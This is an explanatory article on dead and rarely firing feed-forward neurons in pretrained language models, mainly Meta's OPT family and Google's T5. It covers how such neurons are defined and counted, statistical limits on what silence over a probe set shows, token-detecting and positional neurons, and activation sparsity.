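# Dead feed-forward neurons in pretrained language models, and how their share changes with model size

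## What a feed-forward neuron does and what counts as dead

A large language model contains many thousands of small computing units called neurons. In some trained models, a large share of them never switch on for any text tested, and these are usually called dead neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found that more than 70% of the neurons were dead in some layers of the largest model they tested, a 66-billion-parameter member of Meta's OPT family, and that the smaller OPT models had fewer. However, in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) found no dead neurons in the first layer of T5, a Google language model, although very few of its neurons are on at any one moment. Comparing such findings takes care because studies define "dead" differently and use very different amounts of text.

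### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of transformer blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). The attention layer mixes information between tokens, and the feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) report in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, with 8d² per block compared with 4d² for attention, where d is the length of the token's vector.

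The figure of 8d² follows from the layer's shape. The layer maps the token's vector to a wider hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and maps the result back to length d. A typical hidden vector is four times as long as the token's vector, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which gives two matrices of 4d² weights each. One coordinate of the hidden vector is one neuron. Neuron i has its own input weights kᵢ, a bias bᵢ (a single number) and its own output weights vᵢ, and for a token with vector x the layer computes

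f(x) = Σᵢ ReLU(kᵢ·x + bᵢ) vᵢ

plus a constant output bias that is the same for every token. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z): it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

Each neuron takes the dot product of the token's vector x and its input weights kᵢ, then adds a bias bᵢ. If the result, kᵢ·x + bᵢ, is above zero, the neuron fires, and the layer adds the vector vᵢ, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues looked for the inputs that made particular neurons fire most strongly in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. One neuron in the first layer responded most to passages ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. A typical input made between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer fire.

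If kᵢ·x + bᵢ is zero or negative, the neuron's term in the sum is exactly the zero vector, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream on that token, whatever its output weights are.

A silent neuron also learns nothing from the token. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as that weight changes. Write g for the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output on one token. The chain rule then gives, for neuron i:

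- gradient for vᵢ: ReLU(kᵢ·x + bᵢ) g
- gradient for bᵢ: (vᵢ·g) if the neuron fires, otherwise 0
- gradient for kᵢ: (vᵢ·g) x if the neuron fires, otherwise 0

On a token where the neuron is silent, the gradients for its weights are all zero. ReLU multiplies the gradient passing back through it by 1 or 0, with zeros in the same places as in the forward pass. *Exploiting Activation based Gradient Output Sparsity to Accelerate Backpropagation in CNNs* (2021) describes this for image networks. A zero gradient on one token is harmless if the neuron fires on others, because each training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch of text. A neuron that fires on no token in any batch gets no gradient, so training never corrects it. A review, *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), reproduces an early warning that gradient-based training will never adjust the weights of a unit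 that is inactive from the start.

A dead neuron can become active again if its input x changes. The layers below keep learning, and their outputs may shift until kᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, does not reactivate the neuron by itself. If it scales kᵢ and bᵢ by the same factor, the sign of kᵢ·x + bᵢ stays the same.

The number of dead neurons matters in practice because deleting them does not change the model's output on the tested text. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes a pruning method for image networks based on this. The number also matters for interpretation, because any meaning someone reads into a dead neuron's weights played no part in the model's behaviour on that text.

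### Dead neurons and sparse firing

Suppose a researcher runs N tokens of text, called the probe set, through a model. For one layer with m neurons, the researcher fills in a table with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, writing 1 where the neuron fires on the token and 0 where it does not.

A neuron's activation frequency is the average of its column, which is the share of probe tokens on which it fires. A neuron is dead if its column holds only zeros, and alive otherwise. The dead fraction is the number of dead neurons divided by m. The average of a row is the share of the layer's neurons that are active on one token. Activation sparsity is one minus that share, averaged over all tokens. Li and colleagues note that a freshly initialised layer has an activation sparsity of about 50%, because random weights give positive and negative results about equally often.

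Dead neurons and activation sparsity are easy to confuse, and a short identity connects them. The average of the whole table comes out the same whether one averages the rows first or the columns first. Dead neurons contribute nothing to it. Hence

share active per token = (1 − dead fraction) × mean activation frequency of alive neurons.

A layer can therefore be sparse because many of its neurons are dead, because its living neurons rarely fire, or both. For example, two hypothetical layers of 10,000 neurons could each have an average of 300 neurons firing per token. In layer A, 7,000 neurons are dead and the other 3,000 fire on 10% of tokens on average. In layer B, no neurons are dead, and they fire on 3% of tokens on average.

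| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dead fraction | 70% | 0% |
| Mean activation frequency of alive neurons | 10% | 3% |
| Neurons active on an average token | 300 | 300 |
| Activation sparsity | 97% | 97% |

Activation sparsity alone cannot distinguish these layers, but the difference matters for pruning. Pruning can remove 7,000 neurons from layer A without affecting results on the probe set, whereas every neuron in layer B is active on at least one token. A sparsity of 97% means only that the dead fraction is between 0% and 97%.

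The difference appears over many tokens. If each living neuron fires at its layer's average rate, independently from token to token, about 70% of layer A is still unused after 100 tokens and will remain so. In layer B the unused share is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, and keeps falling as more tokens are processed.

Real layers also differ in this way, even within a single model. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer and measured the share of neurons that fired on an average token and the share that fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. These shares were 4.1% and 13.3% in the first layer, and 3.0% and 95.6% in the last. Dividing the first share by the second shows that the neurons in use fired on average on roughly 31% of tokens in the first layer and roughly 3% in the last.

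"Dead" has also meant more than silent. Wild and Anderson note that the word has traditionally meant both that a neuron outputs zero on every input tested and that it cannot recover. They found that silence did not always mean a neuron couldn't recover, since some neurons that were silent on the first batch of training switched on later. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead only if it becomes inactive during training and remains so. *Aurora* (2026), a paper about an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), defines a component as dead if it persistently gets both a weak gradient signal and small weight updates, regardless of whether it fires.

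From here on, a dead neuron is one that fires on no token of the probe set, unless the text gives another criterion. Anyone with a copy of the finished model can apply this definition, but the dead fraction depends on the probe set. Adding text to the probe set can only lower the dead fraction or leave it unchanged, because a neuron that fired on the original text still counts as alive.

### What silence on N tokens can show

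A neuron that never activates on a probe set may be unable to activate on any text, or it may respond only to something too rare to appear in the probe set. Voita and colleagues raise both possibilities for the neurons they counted but do not settle the question.

Theoretical work sometimes uses a stricter definition. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) counts a neuron as dead only if it has no gradient for any possible input, which no sample of text can establish. Unless kᵢ is zero, some vector x always satisfies kᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0 and would make the neuron fire, but there may be no text that produces such a vector. In extreme cases, the weights alone can prove that none does. Most current transformers rescale the token's vector just before the feed-forward layer, which caps its length at some value R. This means kᵢ·x can never exceed R‖kᵢ‖, where ‖kᵢ‖ is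 the length of kᵢ. If bᵢ < −R‖kᵢ‖, no text can make the neuron fire. Without such a proof, researchers have to rely on statistics.

If a neuron never fires on a sample of N tokens, we can estimate how often it could still fire with a method used in medicine to estimate how common a side effect could be when a small trial records no cases. Suppose the neuron fires on each token with probability p, independently of the other tokens. The chance that it stays silent on all N tokens is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which Carter and Woolson (2004) derive in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so for large N the limit is about 3/N.

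Probe sets in this literature vary in size by a factor of more than two thousand. Wild and Anderson judged neurons on 8,192 tokens, Li and colleagues on 409,600, and Voita and colleagues on over 20 million. Probe sets of about 1 million tokens also occur. The last column below gives the chance that each probe set misses a neuron that fires once per million tokens on average.

| Tokens in probe set | 95% upper bound on activation frequency | The same, as a rate | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million neuron |
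|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 1 in 2,700 | 99% |
| 409,600 | 0.00073% | 1 in 137,000 | 66% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 1 in 333,000 | 37% |
| 20 million | 0.000015% | 1 in 6.7 million | about 2 in a billion |

A neuron that is "dead" on 8,192 tokens could still fire several hundred times in a million tokens. A count from such a small sample is useful for tracking neurons that drop out of regular use during training, but it is weak evidence that a neuron has no function.

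The bound also applies to only one neuron at a time. If a layer had 30,000 neurons and each fired at a rate of 3/N, about 1,500 would still look dead. To cover all 30,000 at once with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni correction replaces the 3 with ln(30,000/0.05), which is about 13.3. The bound is then more than four times looser, but for 20 million tokens it is still below one firing per million tokens.

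A more serious problem is that tokens are not independent draws, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and share its subject, language and style. The television neuron that Geva and colleagues found would presumably fire repeatedly in an article about a sitcom and hardly ever in one about geology. For a neuron like that, the number of documents in the probe set matters more than the number of tokens. The 8,192 tokens of Wild and Anderson are 16 sequences of 512 tokens each. If a neuron's firing depends entirely on the subject of the sequence and it never fires on those 16, we can only conclude, by the exact formula, that its subject comes up in fewer than about 17% of sequences. The 409,600 tokens of Li and colleagues are 800 sequences of the same length, and the corresponding limit is about one sequence in 267.

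In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) counted the neurons that stayed unused as the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model processed passages from Wikipedia. After 150 tokens, about 50% were still unused on average. They compared this with random firing, where every neuron is equally likely to fire on every token and the unused share after t tokens is sᵗ, with s being the layer's activation sparsity. At the model's average sparsity of 97%, that share would be roughly 1% after 150 tokens. They took the gap as a clear sign that the model reuses neurons from one token to the next.

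Part of that gap would appear even if tokens were independent, because the random curve assumes that all neurons in a layer fire equally often, and dead or rarely firing neurons raise the unused share. With independent tokens, layer A from the example above would also have 70% of its neurons unused after 150 tokens, while the formula predicted 1%. The same caution applies to *ReLU$^2$ Wins* (2024), which reports that in models with about a billion parameters, the share of neurons reused from preceding tokens rises much faster than the share active. Reuse is about 5% where 2% of neurons are active, and about 30% where 7% are. A cleaner test would use each neuron's measured firing frequency and then compare running text with the same tokens' activations in shuffled order.

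A neuron's activations on different tokens are almost certainly correlated, because many neurons respond to a topic, so a probe set provides less evidence than the same number of independent tokens would. The figures in the table are best read as the strongest conclusions that a neuron's silence could support. They also apply only to text like the probe text, since a neuron that is silent on 20 million tokens of English may fire often on Korean.

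### Why GELU and SiLU leave no exact zeros

Everything so far assumes ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for all negative inputs. Many later models use smoother functions, mostly GELU and SiLU. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe all three functions with one formula, z·σ(βz), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives SiLU when β = 1, closely approximates GELU when β = 1.7, and approaches ReLU as β grows. For any finite β, σ(βz) shrinks toward zero as z becomes more negative but never reaches it, so the product is zero only at z = 0. At z = −2, for example, ReLU gives 0, GELU about −0.05 and SiLU about −0.24.

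Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 97% of the values in the hidden vectors of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, which uses ReLU, were zero, compared with 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B, which uses SiLU. By the strict definition, a model with GELU or SiLU has almost no dead neurons, even if thousands of its neurons do nothing useful. The gradient also doesn't vanish completely, because both functions have a nonzero slope at almost every negative input.

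To count dead neurons in such models, researchers have to replace "zero" with "close to zero". Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call a neuron inactive if its output stays within a small distance ε of zero, and use ε = 0.01 in one experiment on image networks. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, keep the exact zero for ReLU. For other activation functions, they count a neuron as dead if its value stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data.

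A threshold of this kind affects the two smooth functions differently. On the far negative side, GELU is within 0.1 of zero once z is below about −1.5, but SiLU only once z is below about −3.5. A neuron whose z stays near −2 on every token is therefore dead by the ±0.1 rule in a GELU model and alive in a SiLU model. In a ReLU model, it would be dead by the strict definition. When two models with different activation functions show different dead fractions under this rule, some of the difference may come from the shape of the curve rather than from what the neurons have learned.

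## The measurement in the OPT models

OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformers) is a family of language models that Meta released in 2022 so that outside researchers could study them. Meta built nine sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to roughly match the GPT-3 models in size and performance (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). All nine use ReLU, so counting dead neurons requires no threshold. Meta published the weights of every size up to 66 billion parameters but gave access to the largest model only on request. Voita and colleagues studied the family up to 66 billion parameters.

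### The models and the probe text

Zhang and colleagues give the number of layers and the length of the token's vector for each model size. The hidden vector is four times as long as the token's vector in every OPT model, according to a table in *μ-MoE* (2025), a paper about pruning. Multiplying the hidden vector's length by the number of layers gives the number of neurons.

| OPT model | Layers | Length of token's vector | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
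|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| 350M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| 2.7B | 32 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| 6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |
| 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 20,480 | 819,200 |
| 30B | 48 | 7,168 | 28,672 | 1,376,256 |
| 66B | 64 | 9,216 | 36,864 | 2,359,296 |

The largest model in the table has 64 times as many neurons as the smallest, the 125M model, and each of its layers has as many neurons as that whole model. The same percentage therefore represents very different numbers of neurons in the two models.

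All sizes share a training corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens, most of it English, but other settings changed along with size. The peak learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, fell from 0.0006 for the 125M model to 0.00008 for the 66B model. The batch size, the amount of text used for each update, grew from 0.5 million tokens for the smallest model to 4 million for the 13B and 30B models, then dropped to 2 million for the 66B model. The learning-rate schedule covers 300 billion tokens, or 600,000 updates for the smallest model, 75,000 for the 30B model and 150,000 for the 66B model. A trend across these models may therefore reflect differences in Meta's training settings as well as in model size.

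Voita and colleagues counted dead neurons using over 20 million tokens of text. They started with the collection of over 5 million tokens that they used for all their other experiments. It contained Wikipedia articles, school-style mathematics problems (DM Mathematics) and posts from the technology forum Hacker News, all from the validation and test parts of the Pile, a public text collection. It also contained Reddit comments and computer code. They then added more Wikipedia, mathematics and code, and four new kinds of text: proceedings of the European Parliament, US legal opinions, abstracts of medical papers, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange.

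Those four additions make it less likely that a neuron is counted as dead by accident. Zhang and colleagues trained OPT on only some parts of the Pile, because other parts made training unstable or seemed unsuitable, and their list of included parts contains none of the four. A neuron that never fired on any of this text was therefore inactive on both familiar material and material from outside the main training sources. However, the training corpus also contained novels, news stories, film subtitles, patents and a great deal of general web text, and Voita and colleagues name none of these among their probe sources. A neuron that fires only on dialogue in fiction, for example, could be counted as dead.

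### Recording one layer at a time

The 66B model is too large for a single graphics processor (GPU). At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 132 gigabytes, and the GPUs Meta used to train OPT hold 80 gigabytes each. One block of the model, with its attention and feed-forward layers, has about a billion parameters and takes up about 2 gigabytes. Voita and colleagues therefore kept the model in the computer's main memory and loaded one layer at a time onto the GPU.

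The researcher loads the first block onto the GPU, runs the text through it, and records which neurons have a nonzero value on which tokens. The second block then replaces the first on the GPU and takes the first block's output vectors as input, and so on up the stack. The procedure needs no gradients, and it can stop after the lower layers if the researcher only needs those.

The measurement needs very little storage. To find dead neurons, it is enough to keep one yes-or-no entry per neuron, which starts at "no" and switches permanently to "yes" the first time the neuron fires. To find activation frequencies, one counter per neuron is enough, which means fewer than 2.4 million counters even for the 66B model, however long the text is. Neither record includes how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron that reached 0.001 once counts as alive, just like one that regularly reaches 5, so the count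 of dead neurons, if anything, understates how many neurons contribute almost nothing.

### Where the dead neurons lie

Voita and colleagues found the dead neurons in the first half of the network. In the second half, almost every neuron fires on some input. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of neurons are dead. Larger models have more dead neurons than smaller ones, except for the 350M model.

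The 70% figure applies to individual layers, not the whole model. If dead neurons occur only in the lower 32 of the 66B model's 64 layers, they must make up less than 50% of the model's neurons. If each of those 32 layers were exactly 70% dead, the share would be 35%. But "some layers" could mean only two, and the dead neurons in two layers at 70% would be only about 2% of the model's neurons. The published text does not narrow this range. It also gives no percentage for any other model size, because Voita and colleagues show the shares for each layer and size only as curves in a plot. Anyone who wants to fit a formula to the growth with size would have to rerun the measurement on the public weights.

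A layer of the 66B model with more than 70% dead neurons has at least 25,800 dead neurons and at most about 11,060 living ones. Those living neurons are fewer than the 16,384 total neurons in a layer of the 6.7B model. Judging by the probe text, the extra width of these layers has therefore not simply added working neurons to the ones a smaller model would have.

Singh and Sajjad later found a similar contrast between the two halves in a separate count. They used text from question-answering and classification tasks and found that 23.35% of neurons were dead in the first layer of the 6.7B model, 0.24% in a middle layer and 0.14% in the last.

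Voita and colleagues also measured how often the living neurons fire. On average, they fire less often in larger models, and within a model they fire least often in the layers with the most dead neurons. More dead neurons and less frequent firing both reduce the share of neurons active on a given token. As an invented example, suppose a layer in a small model is 20% dead and its living neurons fire on 4% of tokens, while a layer in a large model is 70% dead and its living neurons fire on 2%. The active share is then 3.2% in the small model's layer and 0.6% in the large model's.

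Excluding dead neurons from the average does not explain why the living neurons fire less often in larger models, because removing the least active neurons raises the average. If two models differed only in that some rarely firing neurons had gone completely silent in the larger one, its living neurons would fire more often on average. Voita and colleagues found the opposite, so the living neurons must differ too.

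This pattern fits the idea that dead neurons are the low end of a continuous range of activation frequencies. If a layer's frequencies range from one token in ten down to one in a billion, lowering them all would reduce the average and leave more neurons firing too rarely to detect in 20 million tokens. The pattern would also fit if a separate group of neurons had permanently stopped activating and the others had become more specialised. The two averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but a histogram of activation frequencies could help. It should show a smooth tail down to the detection limit if the first explanation is right, and a gap if the second is.

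Their results first appeared as a preprint in September 2023 and then in the *Findings of the ACL*, a conference volume on language processing, in August 2024. The main numbers are the same in both versions. In the published version, Voita and colleagues added a limitations section, where they warn that the results may not carry over to other architectures and activation functions, and that models larger than 66 billion parameters may behave differently. They also added that later work on other models had confirmed some of their findings, but this remark covers only the neurons that follow a token's position and those that suppress words, not the dead neurons.

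### Testing whether a neuron detects a token

To understand why so few neurons fire in the early layers, Voita and colleagues looked at what activates the living neurons there. For every firing, they recorded the token the model was reading, then counted how many different tokens were needed to account for at least 95% of each neuron's firings. The count might run to thousands for a neuron that responds to a broad grammatical pattern, but in the largest models it was only one to five for a substantial share of the living neurons in the lower half of the layers.

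Such a neuron may still ignore its token most of the time. It might fire on "school" only in phrases like "high school", for example. Voita and colleagues therefore set a stricter test for what they call token-detecting neurons, or token detectors:

1. Keep only neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of firings.
2. Among those tokens, keep only the ones on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the times they occur.
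3. Check that the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of the neuron's firings.

The first and third steps ensure that the neuron rarely fires on tokens other than its own. The second ensures that it almost always fires on its own tokens, whatever text comes before them. To see how the steps work together, suppose a neuron fires 10,000 times in the probe text, as follows.

| Token | Occurrences in the text | Firings on this token | Share of occurrences |
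|---|---|---|---|
| school | 6,100 | 6,000 | 98% |
| School | 2,550 | 2,500 | 98% |
| schools | 2,000 | 1,100 | 55% |
| all others | | 400 | |

The three listed tokens account for 96% of the firings, so the neuron passes the first step. The second step removes "schools", because the neuron fires on only slightly more than half of its occurrences. The remaining two tokens account for only 85% of the firings, so the neuron fails. If "schools" had occurred only 1,150 times, the neuron would have fired on 96% of its occurrences, so the token would have stayed in and the neuron would have qualified.

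Voita and colleagues excluded the begin-of-sentence token, an artificial marker at the start of each text, from these calculations. For many neurons, this marker causes most of the firings. The researchers do not state whether they also excluded it when they counted dead neurons. Excluding it could raise the count, because a neuron that fires only on the marker would then be counted as dead.

Larger models have more token detectors than smaller ones, and the 66B model has 5,351. Most detectors respond to variants of a single word. Voita and colleagues show one neuron that responds to "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space, and another that responds to "he", "him" and "himself".

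Each layer of the 66B model has detectors for at most about 1,500 different tokens, but the layers together cover over 10,000. OPT uses the GPT-2 tokenizer, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so roughly a fifth of the vocabulary has at least one detector. The total is much higher than any single layer's count because each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it do not. Voita and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, a group of models that divide up a task, rather than a chain in which each layer refines the work of the one before.

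The number of detectors also varies across layers differently in small and large models. In the smaller models it rises and then falls. In models with 13 billion parameters or more, the first layer already has many detectors, and the number then goes through three distinct stages of steady rise or fall. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models perform more complicated reasoning in more distinct stages, but a count of neurons that respond to single words is weak evidence for that.

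"Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional" repeats the analysis for sequences of two and three tokens. The test for three-token sequences is the same, except that up to 50 sequences may account for a neuron's firings. Again, larger models have more specialised neurons, and the number of sequences covered rises sharply at 30 billion parameters.

#### How much the detectors account for

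Voita and colleagues write that many of the living early neurons detect tokens or short sequences. Only a modest share pass the strict test for detecting single tokens. The 5,351 that do are about 0.2% of the 66B model's neurons. Even if all of them were in the first half of the model and half of the neurons there were dead, they would be less than 1% of the living ones there. A larger group of neurons need only one to five tokens to explain their firings, but they pass only the first step of the test, and many may also depend on context.

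The test also has no stated minimum number of firings, which matters when comparing model sizes. A neuron that fires once in 5 million tokens, on a token that occurs only once in the text, passes all three steps with a perfect score, even though one firing is not enough to tell what the neuron responds to. Since living neurons in larger models fire more rarely, larger models could have more of these accidental detectors, which may explain some of the reported growth. Repeating the test with a minimum of, say, 20 firings would show how much.

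Many detectors are certainly genuine, though. Neurons for "school" or "weather" respond to common words, so they had many chances to fail the test. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes similar neurons in another model family. These "unigram neurons" respond nearly every time to one specific word or word fragment and hardly ever to anything else. They are the most common type the study identified and occur mainly in the first two layers. GPT-2 does not use ReLU, so neurons that detect single words do not depend on that activation function.

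#### Detectors that write against their own word

Voita and colleagues were more surprised by what a token detector adds to the residual stream than by what makes it fire. A firing neuron adds a multiple of its output weights vᵢ to the token's vector. At the top of the network, the model compares that vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a closer match makes that token more likely to be the next token. Comparing vᵢ directly with the same stored vectors gives a score for every token. When the neuron fires, it makes tokens with high positive scores more likely and tokens with strongly negative scores less likely.

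Voita and colleagues looked at both ends of this list, whereas earlier work, including that of Geva and her co-authors, had looked only at the positive end. One neuron in layer 10 of the 66B model detects "school" and its variants. Its highest scores, around 0.1, are for "girl", "boy", "House" and "district", which are plausible continuations after "school". Its lowest scores, down to about −0.15, are for "School", "schools" and "school". The neuron for "weather", in layer 5, has high scores for "patterns" and "conditions" and negative scores for "weather" itself.

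Over 80% of the token detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens that make them fire, although those tokens are not always at the very bottom of the list. That share is well above the roughly half one would expect if output weights were unrelated to what makes a neuron fire. The result also offers a check on the detector test, which uses only firings and not output weights, because accidental detectors would presumably show no such preference.

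The detectors indicate that some information about the current word is removed by subtraction. The usual account before this was that it gradually disappears under what later layers add. The word after "school" is rarely "school" again, and these neurons remove the part of the vector that would favour a repeat. As far as Voita and colleagues knew, nobody had previously described neurons with this role. The result also shows that a neuron can be inactive on nearly all text and still have a clear function. For example, a neuron that fires only on "weather" will be inactive for thousands of tokens at a stretch.

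### Neurons that fire only at the start of a text

While counting dead neurons, Voita and colleagues found some that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. These neurons fire in every document, so they count as alive under the definition used here, but from perhaps the fourth token onward they contribute no more than a dead neuron does.

The measured activation frequency of a neuron that fires only at certain positions depends on how the researcher prepares the text. OPT reads up to 2,048 tokens at once, so a neuron that fires only at the first three positions of every full-length text has an activation frequency of about 0.15%. If the researcher cuts the same text into pieces of 128 tokens, the frequency rises to 2.3%. If the researcher discards the first few positions as unrepresentative, the neuron is counted as dead.

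These cases led Voita and colleagues to search for neurons whose firing depends on position in general. They used full-length texts from Wikipedia, the mathematics problems and the code. For each neuron, they compared the activation frequency f(p) at each position p with the overall frequency f. The measure is the mutual information between firing and position:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [ f(p) log( f(p)/f ) + (1 − f(p)) log( (1 − f(p))/(1 − f) ) ]

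T is 2,048 and the sum runs over all positions. If the neuron fires equally often at every position, f(p) always equals f and I is zero. The more its firing depends on position, the larger I becomes. A neuron counted as positional if I was above 0.05.

The neurons that prompted the search would often fail this test and so not be counted as positional. For a neuron that always fires at the first three positions and never elsewhere, position completely determines its behaviour. Yet I is only about 0.011 with natural logarithms, or 0.016 with base 2, because three positions make little difference to an average over 2,048. To reach the threshold, such a neuron would have to fire at the first 18 positions with natural logarithms, or the first 12 with base 2.

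Some of the positional neurons that pass have a regular pattern. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten neurons each switch on and off over alternating ranges of positions. Their ranges are shifted copies of one another. Together they cover every position, and removing any one neuron would leave a gap. Such oscillating neurons are the most common positional type in models smaller than 6.7 billion parameters and are missing from the larger ones, where neurons respond to position more loosely.

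Voita and colleagues also trained 125M models on a smaller collection of 3 billion tokens. Models trained for 50,000 and 150,000 batches already had strongly positional neurons, but oscillating ones appeared only in the model trained for 300,000. A model trained without built-in information about position also developed positional neurons, but none that oscillated. Voita and colleagues do not report how many neurons were dead in these models, so the experiment shows only that the roles of living neurons can still change late in training.

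### The 350M model

The 350M model is the exception. Voita and colleagues found no dead neurons in it, and its neurons do not specialise in a few tokens as the living neurons of the other models do. It does have positional neurons.

The 350M model differs from the rest in where it applies layer normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales a vector so that its values have a standard average and spread. Write x for the token's vector in the residual stream, F for an attention or feed-forward layer, and LN for layer normalisation. The two designs are:

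- in the other OPT models, x becomes x + F(LN(x))
- in the 350M model, x becomes LN(x + F(x))

In the first design, each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original stream, which is not rescaled between layers. In the second, the model normalises the residual stream itself after every addition. The feed-forward layer gets a normalised input in both designs, because in the 350M model, which uses the second, it directly follows the normalisation after the attention layer. The difference in dead neurons therefore can't be explained simply by one design normalising the feed-forward layer's input and the other not.

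Voita and colleagues conclude that apparently minor implementation details can considerably affect how interpretable a model's parts are. The evidence for this particular detail comes from only one model, but it rules out some simpler explanations. The 350M model has no dead neurons even though it uses ReLU and the same training corpus as the others, so ReLU and that corpus together do not make dead neurons inevitable. Its size cannot explain the absence either, since it lies between the 125M and 1.3B models, which both fit the general pattern. Its learning rate of 0.0003 also lies between theirs.

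To show that the position of the normalisation is responsible, someone would have to train two models that differ only in that position and count the dead neurons in both. Without that comparison, it is best to exclude the 350M model from the size trend and use the other seven.

### Silence and rare patterns

Voita and colleagues leave open whether the silent neurons cannot fire at all or fire only on patterns too rare to appear in the probe set. Comparing the probe set with OPT's training corpus gives an idea of how rare such patterns would have to be.

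The probe set is about one nine-thousandth the size of the training corpus. By the bound from the previous section, a neuron that stays silent on 20 million independent tokens could still fire about once in 6.7 million, or roughly 27,000 times over 180 billion tokens. In the 66B model, which was trained on batches of 2 million tokens, such a neuron would fire about once every three batches and keep receiving gradients throughout training. A neuron that Voita and colleagues call "dead" could therefore have been changed by training thousands of times. This rate is an upper bound, and most of the dead neurons may fire far less often.

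Rare-word detectors are unlikely to account for all the silent neurons, at least if each word has one detector. In the 66B model, two layers with 70% dead neurons contain about 51,600 dead neurons in total, more than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and a 20-million-token sample will contain most of that vocabulary. This argument is somewhat weakened because *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that the neurons for a given token often have many near-duplicates, so one missing word could account for several silent neurons. The argument is weaker still if neurons detect sequences of two or three tokens, because there are vastly more of these than single tokens and most never occur in a sample of this size.

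Voita and colleagues argue that their interpretation holds whether the silent neurons are dead or respond only to very rare patterns. They think early layers have many neurons relative to the number of simple patterns they encode, which leaves room for neurons dedicated to particular patterns, and neurons dedicated to very rare patterns would further support this. But if both outcomes fit the interpretation, the number of silent neurons alone can't test it, and the support has to come from the neurons that do activate.

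Counting the dead neurons repeatedly as the probe set grows, for example at 1, 5, 20 and 100 million tokens, would better separate the two readings. The dead fraction should keep falling if most of the silent neurons respond to rare patterns, and level off if most can't fire at all. Voita and colleagues had collections of 5 million and 20 million tokens, but they report the dead fraction only for the larger one.

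## Sparse firing without dead neurons

In the OPT models, the layers with the most dead neurons are also the ones whose living neurons fire least often. But a layer can fire sparsely without having dead neurons. Li and colleagues found that T5's feed-forward layers are about as sparse as OPT's, yet in the layer where they checked every neuron, none was dead. They also found that larger T5 models are sparser than smaller ones, but this is not further evidence that dead neurons increase with model size.

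### How sparse T5 becomes

T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, each a stack of transformer blocks. T5-Base, with 220 million parameters, has 12 blocks in each stack and 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer, all with ReLU. Li and colleagues trained it to fill in stretches of text removed from passages in C4, a large collection of web text.

Before training, about half of the hidden values were nonzero. After training, an average of 2.7% were nonzero across all layers, or about 83 active neurons per layer on each token. (The figure in the paper's abstract is 3.0%.) The share ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. Most of the drop came early in training, and the share then stayed fairly stable.

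The training objective did not reward inactive neurons. Li and colleagues saw the same fall in BERT, another Google language model, and in transformers that classify images. They also plotted BERT's pre-activations, the values that go into ReLU, which were centred on zero at the start of training but quickly became negative on average.

A small number of active neurons also seems to be enough for good performance. Li and colleagues trained versions of T5 that keep only the k largest values in each hidden vector and set the rest to zero. With k = 128 in the 3-billion-parameter T5, which has 16,384 neurons per layer, accuracy fell by only about 0.3%. This model used under 1% of each layer's neurons for any one token, but the 128 neurons could differ between tokens.

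### A direct count in one layer

An average of 2.7% of neurons firing per token could also arise if the same 2.7% fired on every token and the rest never did. To check this, Li and colleagues ran 409,600 tokens of C4 text through a pretrained T5-Base model and recorded how often each neuron in the first encoder layer fired.

Every neuron in the layer fired at least once. A few fired on about half of the tokens, while 93.5% fired on fewer than 10%. The least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four tokens in the whole sample, but 99% of neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens.

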